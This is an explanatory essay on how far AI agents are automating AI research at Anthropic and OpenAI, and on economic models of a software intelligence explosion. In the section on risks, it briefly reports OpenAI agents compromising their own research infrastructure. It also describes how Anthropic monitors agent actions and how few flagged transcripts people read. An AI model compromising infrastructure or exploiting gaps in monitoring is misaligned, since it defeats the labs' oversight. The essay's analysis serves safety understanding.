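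Every domain in those mixtures had answers that a program or a small model could check against a key. Yin and colleagues' reward model is one way to train in domains without a key, but it predicts what people like, so it helps most where people can recognise a good answer when they read it.

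## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own research

Most of the experiments so far used small models, but the argument is about frontier models, which only a few companies develop. Outsiders can't see how those companies divide the work between people and agents. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added an outside view, based on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic.

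### More code and faster programs

In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and that its records trace to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the records have gaps and people didn't write all of the remaining lines.

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still thinks it implies a large gain, because coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output in every economic model he tried. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with him. The assumption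 is doubtful, because many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI had the same effect as making everyone work about 1.55 times as fast.

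By October, staff who used the best internal model estimated their gain at about 12-fold. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that this is double what they had estimated with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought in informal polls, and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

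Anthropic also gives each new model the same programming task. The model receives code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Clark's *Automating AI Research* lists the average speedups: 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 in November, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 times for Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

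The progress between models is real, but the size of the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a speedup of real training. The task also has a fixed goal and is timed, so it is the kind of scored problem that agents already do well.

Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring research judgement. It used 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had chosen a direction that turned out badly. Claude models were shown the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the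 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview generally chooses better than researchers do.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September, Anthropic introduced a measure of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it along with measures of how the company oversees its agents and divides its computing power. The research and development measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large pieces of the work under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

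Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, over 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic produced the figures. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including messages and documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them the most specific kind. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

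A model may rate its own family's work too highly. If it does so by the same amount every month, the 26% is too high but the upward trend is still real. The cut-off between levels makes the trend harder to interpret. When a slightly better model moves a task from AL3 to AL4, the index counts the whole task as led by Claude, even if the task takes nearly as long as before. If many tasks were already just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have produced most of the rise.

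In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figures are good evidence that AI does more of the work, but they don't measure how quickly the models improve.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

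OpenAI's agents do much more work than they did at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June their total running time was shorter than people's. These figures measure effort rather than results, since an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea still adds a full day to the total.

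OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. That figure covers six months, so it may be out of date for the newest models. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, so these interventions don't contradict the announcement. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which are probably more common in open-ended research.

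OpenAI sorted the agents' output into research activities from a list by Epoch AI. Every activity had grown since January, including technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. A plan takes far fewer words than a program, so a count of tokens would make planning look small however much of it the agents did. But OpenAI confirms that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. This matches the shadow evaluations, in which agents handled the engineering well but chose badly between ideas.

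### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which the team spends five writing code and five waiting for training runs. If agents write the code ten times as fast, that half takes half a week, and the project takes five and a half weeks. It runs about 1.8 times as fast, not ten times. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the time run *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the speedup of the whole is

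$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

This is known as Amdahl's law, after a similar calculation for computers. The table gives the overall speedup for three values of *p*.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | If that part runs ten times as fast | If that part takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

Claude already writes code faster than people at Anthropic can review it, so code review has become a limit. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to become a more important limit as other limits disappear.

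The first row shows that if the work Claude leads took up 26% of research time, cutting that time to zero would make research only 1.35 times as fast. Speeding up the work in which AI only assists could make a much bigger difference. If AI helps with 90% of the work, making that part 2.25 times as fast is enough to double the overall pace.

The formula assumes that the team does the same work as before, only faster, but agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the supervising engineer thought a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of the errors unfixed, so the fixes didn't necessarily save it four years of work. For the same reason, staff can sincerely report large multiples even if the pace of research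 increases much less.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure that pace directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training, computing power and staff numbers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

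METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

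METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. In interviews, staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. This matches the calculation, in which moderately speeding up most of the work helps more than fully automating a quarter of it.

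The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later growth look steeper. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its scores the better guide.

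Estimates of acceleration also depend on whether they include unreleased models. The system card (a model's safety report) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. People who see only the public models could still argue that progress has been steady apart from one jump with Mythos. The difference between public and unreleased models may help explain why Epoch AI's public index has not yet shown a second acceleration.

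METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. This seriously limits how well the index supports the claim that gains will spread to every domain. METR also says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

Most of the evidence that METR found informative is missing from the public version, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers found hard to interpret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster, but accepted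 that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, although he thinks it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

### Above or below a doubling

A doubling matters because Anthropic's risk reports compare the effect of AI with a factor of two when assessing a safety threshold. That threshold, for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, is in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities.

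Anthropic's public statements have left different impressions of how much AI is speeding up research. In August, the company said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI systems were doing a growing part of the work on their own successors, and that companies should slow down. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more in the Opus 5.5 system card later that month, and did not find a sustained doubling due to AI.

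These statements don't strictly contradict one another, because AI can speed up research by a worrying amount without doubling its pace. But the private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR thought the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

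METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but credits the investigation to her colleagues, thinks Anthropic has also crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

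Whether research has reached Anthropic's threshold of double the earlier pace may depend on whether the threshold covers all causes or only the effect of AI. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the total meets the threshold, but AI alone has made research only about 1.8 times as fast. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than the difference between 1.8 and 2, so the data can't show whether the threshold has been reached under either definition. A rule that depends on such an imprecise measurement needs to specify in advance what the company will do when the range of estimates includes the threshold.

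OpenAI set its highest threshold for self-improvement well above the acceleration that Anthropic counts as dramatic. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a model generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

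### What the thresholds are for

Safety tests go out of date sooner when AI progress speeds up. If a developer checks for dangerous abilities every six months and progress doubles in speed, a model changes as much between two checks as it used to in a year. To keep the same margin, the developer would have to test every three months and develop harder tests and better safeguards twice as fast.

The acceleration can begin before full automation, a point METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

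The agents themselves are another risk. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who took control of one could subtly influence the systems it helps build. Agents can also cause trouble without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments.

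Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its main research platform, and a monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 actions. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes the 50 most urgent, about one in 2,000, to people to read. The company relies on automated checks for the rest.

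Clark gives an example of how faults could compound as models build their successors. If a method for making models behave as intended is 99.9% accurate, and each generation inherits the last one's errors uncorrected, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. Regular checks by people would change this result completely, but faster research leaves less time for them.

Restricting one dangerous model may not slow the research much. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run GPT-6 Astra because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models. The restriction protects against the restricted model but does little about a threshold that concerns the overall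 pace of research.

### When full automation might come

Clark thinks there is a more than 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He expects a demonstration with a non-frontier model within a year or two, but not in 2026. His main argument is that AI research rarely needs brilliant ideas. Most of the time, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and he thinks agents are already good at much of that work.

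He concedes that AI can't yet come up with radically new ideas, but argues it may not have to. The evidence for this is strongest in engineering. Nearly all the results he lists come from tasks with a numerical score, including the training-code task, *PostTrainBench* and Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. These results provide less evidence about AI's ability to choose a research direction.

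Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's index and gets an earlier date. He calculates that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the first 26%. But the easiest tasks were probably automated first, and OpenAI expects the hardest ones to automate to become the bottleneck.

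Some of the people building these systems don't want to reach that point quickly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules around the time OpenAI announced its research intern. Pachocki and Clark worked together on the September paper by Chan and colleagues about a possible intelligence explosion. Agreement between competitors and outside scientists is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't make the forecasts more precise.

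### What no laboratory has to report

The companies published all of these figures voluntarily, and each chose its own measures. Anthropic's 26% is a share of tasks, while OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays is a ratio of running times, so the figures don't show which company has automated more. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy releases from companies. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

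In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues found gaps in reporting on the share of research that AI carries out, the computing power used for experiments directed by AI, and how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated. Anthropic's index begins to fill the first gap, but it covers one company and relies on that company's own rating. Knowing the source of the ideas matters most for recursive self-improvement, because it would distinguish agents that carry out their colleagues' plans faster from agents that find better ways to train their successors. To measure the contribution of AI's ideas, a company would have to record whether a person or an AI proposed each change to a training run and test how much the change improved the model.

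## Whether the feedback would speed up or run short of compute

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before does not show whether progress will keep accelerating. Better software lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, but each further improvement is usually harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares the strength of these two effects. It considers a case in which AI systems do all the work of AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed, so any acceleration has to come from software. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and harnesses.

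### More researchers, harder problems

Forethought starts with a toy example in which all progress comes from papers. At first, the chips can run one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The table shows what happens if each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before, and if it takes one and a half times as many.

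| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers (3 times as many each time) | Months | Papers (1.5 times as many each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress slows if the work triples while the workforce only doubles. If the work instead grows by half, progress keeps accelerating, and the toy model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. At least one of its assumptions must fail before then.

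Forethought captures the difference in one number, *r*, which is how many times software capacity doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A new ability counts as a doubling if it adds as much to the output of AI systems as a doubling of efficiency would. If *A* is software capacity and *X* is all the research effort so far, then

$$A\propto X^{r}$$

To double *A*, *X* has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new work as the last, but twice as many researchers share it. The time per doubling changes by the factor

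$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{\,1/r-1}$$

If *r* is 1, this factor is 1, and software keeps doubling at a steady rate. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes more. In the table, *r* is about 0.63 on the left and 1.7 on the right.

Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings would improve software about thirtyfold in under a year. If *r* is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the three after the first take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

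*r* can't stay above 1 forever, because there must be a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought sees no reason why that limit should be only slightly above the level of human researchers.

### What past progress suggests about r

To estimate *r* before AI systems do all the research, Forethought looks at how much human effort past improvements took. Its main evidence comes from Epoch AI, which compared how fast several kinds of software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew.

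| Software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, the closest of the five to modern AI. The image recognition estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, and it uses the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for effort.

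These figures cover only efficiency at a fixed task. Forethought thinks better harnesses and faster ways to run a model could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and new abilities could plausibly double it again. Its best guess for *r* is therefore 1 to 4. It then lowers this to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and might have found fewer improvements without that growth. Forethought concludes that accelerating progress on fixed hardware is "at least decently likely".

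This conclusion depends more on the adjustments than on the data. If Forethought had halved the five measured values without raising them first, only Boolean satisfiability would still be above 1, and image recognition would fall to 0.7. Raising the values is reasonable, since new abilities have mattered more than doing old tasks with less compute, but nobody has measured how large the adjustments should be.

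Training time could also slow the feedback, because a frontier model may take months to train. Forethought replies that companies could use some of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish a run in a third of the time and still train the model with the equivalent of ten times as much compute.

### When research has to wait for experiments

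Halving *r* is a rough way to allow for fixed computing power. Economists describe the problem more exactly with a production function, which gives the output from any combination of two inputs:

$$Y=\left(\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power and *L* is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The share α is how much computing power matters at the starting point. With α at 0.5, 1% more of either input speeds up progress by about 0.5%. The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, labour can only partly make up for a lack of computing power. If computing power stays at 1, the pace then cannot exceed $\alpha^{1/\rho}$, however much labour is added. The table shows the pace with α at 0.5 and computing power fixed.

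| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last row is Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time on experiments.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used this function to argue against a software-only acceleration. It conceded that there was no good estimate of ρ for AI research, but gave the example of a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. It argued that at this value an acceleration would fade before software became ten times as efficient.

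Progress stops accelerating once the pace of research reaches a ceiling, because problems keep getting harder. In the toy example where each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, progress accelerates only because the number of researchers doubles each time. Once adding researchers no longer speeds up research, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last.

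Limited computing power weakens the feedback even when it sets no ceiling on research speed. When ρ is 0 and α is 0.5, doubling the labour makes research only 1.4 times as fast, which has the same effect as halving *r*. The effect is larger if computing power matters more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If computing accounts for the other two thirds, and spending reflects how much each input matters, *r* falls to a third of its original value. Forethought's first range of 1 to 4 would become 0.3 to 1.3, and progress would fade over most of that range.

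### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's paper, replied to Epoch AI in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), a post he says he put together quickly. One of his arguments would remove the ceiling altogether. He argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, and doubling both inputs doubles *Y* whatever the value of ρ.

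This works only if small experiments remain useful. A sceptic can say that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that these experiments grow as fast as efficiency improves. Davidson answers that companies can run fewer of them than they could ten years ago, because the largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips. He argues that progress in algorithms should have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck, and it hasn't.

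The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can predict results in large models. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But predicting how a known method will perform is easier than discovering whether a new one works. Even the best batch size in Karpathy's experiments changed between models with 12 and 26 layers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for pretraining by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. Many improvements therefore seem to give their full benefit only in large models.

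They illustrate the worst case with a simple formula for a model's capability *C*, where *T* is the computing power used to train it:

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

Better algorithms help until *A* reaches *T*. After that, capability stays at $T^2$ until the company trains with more computing power. A more hopeful explanation of the same estimates is that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected more chips each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other methods.

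Davidson also doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. The studies covered changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while an acceleration would involve changes by a factor of many thousands. They measured the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Firms adapt to plentiful labour over time, and estimates of ρ over longer periods are closer to 0. AI companies could switch to work that needs few large experiments, such as improving harnesses.

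Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, given how much unlimited expert labour could do to improve experiments, and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This range is an informed guess, as is Epoch AI's use of a figure from manufacturing. Davidson adds that the difference between −0.2 and 0 hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula doesn't really support this, because a thousandfold increase in labour raises the pace 10-fold at −0.2 and 32-fold at 0.

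A commenter on the post objected that the formula assumes labour and computing power are balanced today. If a company had today's chips but only one slow researcher, the formula with ρ at −0.4 implies that adding even billions of brilliant colleagues would make its research only about six times as fast. Real companies are already far more than six times as fast as that company would be. According to the commenter, the computing power available for experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while labour has grown at most 10,000-fold, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two were balanced now. The ceiling could therefore be much higher or lower than the formula suggests, depending on which input is scarcer.

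Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

### What companies buy and what researchers expect

Two of Cunningham's co-authors had earlier tried to estimate how well labour replaces computing power in AI research, using data from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their idea was to look at how companies respond to prices. Computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages over those years. If the two inputs can easily replace each other, companies should have shifted their budgets heavily towards computing. The basic equation is

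$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=c+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}$$

where *w* is the wage, *p* is the price of computing, *c* is a constant for each company, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which equals $1/(1-\rho)$. A σ below 1 means that there is a ceiling, and a σ above 1 means that there isn't.

Measured this way, σ was 2.58, so computing and labour replaced each other easily. The researchers then measured computing by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, dividing the computing used for research by the amount used to train the company's models. Each such experiment needed more computing as models grew. This time σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the margin of error includes zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

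Evidence from the same companies therefore supports both sides, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also weak, because the researchers didn't know how much compute each company used for research and instead multiplied its training compute by a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which could badly distort the lower estimate. They preferred the version with near-frontier experiments but said it shouldn't change anyone's mind by much. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

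For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined a company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while computing power continued to grow at its usual rate. This would multiply the company's research labour by 900. The researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast.

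With 900 times the labour, the production function has research going twice as fast when ρ is −1 and about 20 times as fast when ρ is −0.07. The guesses therefore cover almost the whole range in dispute. Most of the five researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already waiting in a queue. Coding time limits small experiments more than large ones, so abundant labour would help small experiments most. But one researcher warned that some techniques work only at scale, and that training on human feedback, which improves GPT-3 and GPT-4, might do nothing for GPT-2.

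Forethought found its five interviewees through its own contacts and spoke to them in March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. Newer experiments with agents don't settle whether the feedback would run short of compute either. In RSI Arena, agents that used more GPU-hours did not train better models, but the runs were tiny compared with those at a frontier company.

### A calculation for today's laboratories

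Forethought's condition applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. A company can double its pace without meeting this condition, for example by hiring more people. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

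$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon\times 6.5>1$$

The fraction is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and effort is assumed to have done the same, so the fraction is 1. The 6.5 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model gains about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The unknown is ε, the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher.

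The product exceeds 1 only if ε is above 0.15, meaning that each point adds more than 15% to research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which at that rate would roughly double research effort. This is the same balance as an *r* of 1 in Forethought's model.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on researchers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold in between, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point raised it by about 9%, since $1.09^{16}$ is about 4. They therefore conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", but they think it is strengthening.

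Such self-reports probably exaggerate the gain in total research effort, which makes the feedback look stronger than it is. Staff reported a 12-fold gain in October. That amounts to at least 15% per point only if their model scored no more than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4.8 already scored 16 points above it.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, it would have risen by about 19% per point, enough to pass the threshold.

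The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that pretraining efficiency triples each year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole process of making a model. With that figure, the fraction rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so 9% would be enough. If research effort has been growing twice as fast as efficiency, the threshold rises to 31%. Growth in effort may well have sped up recently, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

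The calculation is therefore too fragile to show whether the feedback at the companies would speed up or run short of compute. Two of the researchers who made it, writing for METR (2026), call it "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

An acceleration could also be short-lived, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. By Amdahl's law, if agents can improve only one of two steps that each take half the computing power, training can become at most twice as efficient. The low-level programs that Recursive's system optimised already average 0.754 on a scale with an estimated optimum of 1, so they can become only about a third more efficient. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot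 that helps to pick apples, and note that many observers think agents have so far made only the easiest improvements.

In practice, the supply of chips won't stay fixed. Companies earn more money from better AI models and use it to buy more chips and data. This extra feedback loop makes an acceleration more likely than analyses that assume fixed hardware suggest, but it works more slowly, because companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them.

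### What one measure of efficiency hides

These models describe software with a single number, which can rise quickly even if the software hardly improves in many fields. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow ability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow ability feeds back into research, so a company's AI models could keep getting better at making training efficient without improving much at bookkeeping or law.

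For broad ability to accelerate too, the link between efficiency and broad ability must not weaken too fast. In simplified form, the condition is

$$F+s>1$$

where *F* is the total strength of the feedback and *s* is the percentage change in that link when efficiency rises by 1%. If *F* is 1.2 and *s* is −0.3, the sum is 0.9. Algorithms would then improve at an accelerating rate, but broad ability would not. *s* could be negative if agents soon surpassed people at optimising code while other fields lacked the data to follow.

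Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to favour fields where results are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. The acceleration could still spread to other fields if the narrow system discovered an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its own weights during use. Such an algorithm would be the better general method that the argument for training away weaknesses is meant to work without.

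The compute bottleneck also makes it harder to cover domains one at a time, because training in each new domain uses chips that could have run experiments. Suppose a company has 100 times today's research labour and ρ is −0.2, so research runs at 6 times today's pace. If training on 50 new domains takes half of its computing power, research slows to 3.6 times today's pace. If a general method could cover the same domains with a tenth as much computing, research would run at 5.8 times today's pace.

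In this example, halving the computing power cuts the pace of research by 40%, compared with 30% with today's labour. As research labour becomes more plentiful, diverting computing power to training domain by domain therefore slows research more. Companies would then have a stronger reason to look for methods that generalise, though they might not find any.

Some domains need data from the physical world as well as compute. One researcher Forethought interviewed pointed out that in robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors, such data arrive very slowly compared with the speed of automated researchers. The researcher suggested that the best use of so much automated labour might be to build laboratories that give faster feedback.

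### Experiments that could estimate these numbers

Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how well labour can replace computing power by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of both and comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI agents. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

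Doubling the staff, however, would barely help to distinguish between values of ρ. With α at 0.5, the production function gives 1.41 times the original pace when ρ is 0, 1.40 times when it is −0.2 and 1.33 times when it is −1. No manager could tell these apart, and a trial would need many teams to detect the difference. With 100 times the labour, the pace would be 10, 6 and 2 times the original, respectively. Only agents make such a large increase practical, and a company could run a small trial now by varying their number from one to hundreds on the same fixed set of chips.

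Researchers could also test whether methods that agents find in small runs still work in large ones, which would show whether small experiments can replace large ones. Only a few companies have enough chips to do this at frontier scale. Researchers could also train models using old methods on new data, and new methods on old data. If most of the improvement came from the data, better algorithms would contribute less to an acceleration than they do in these models.

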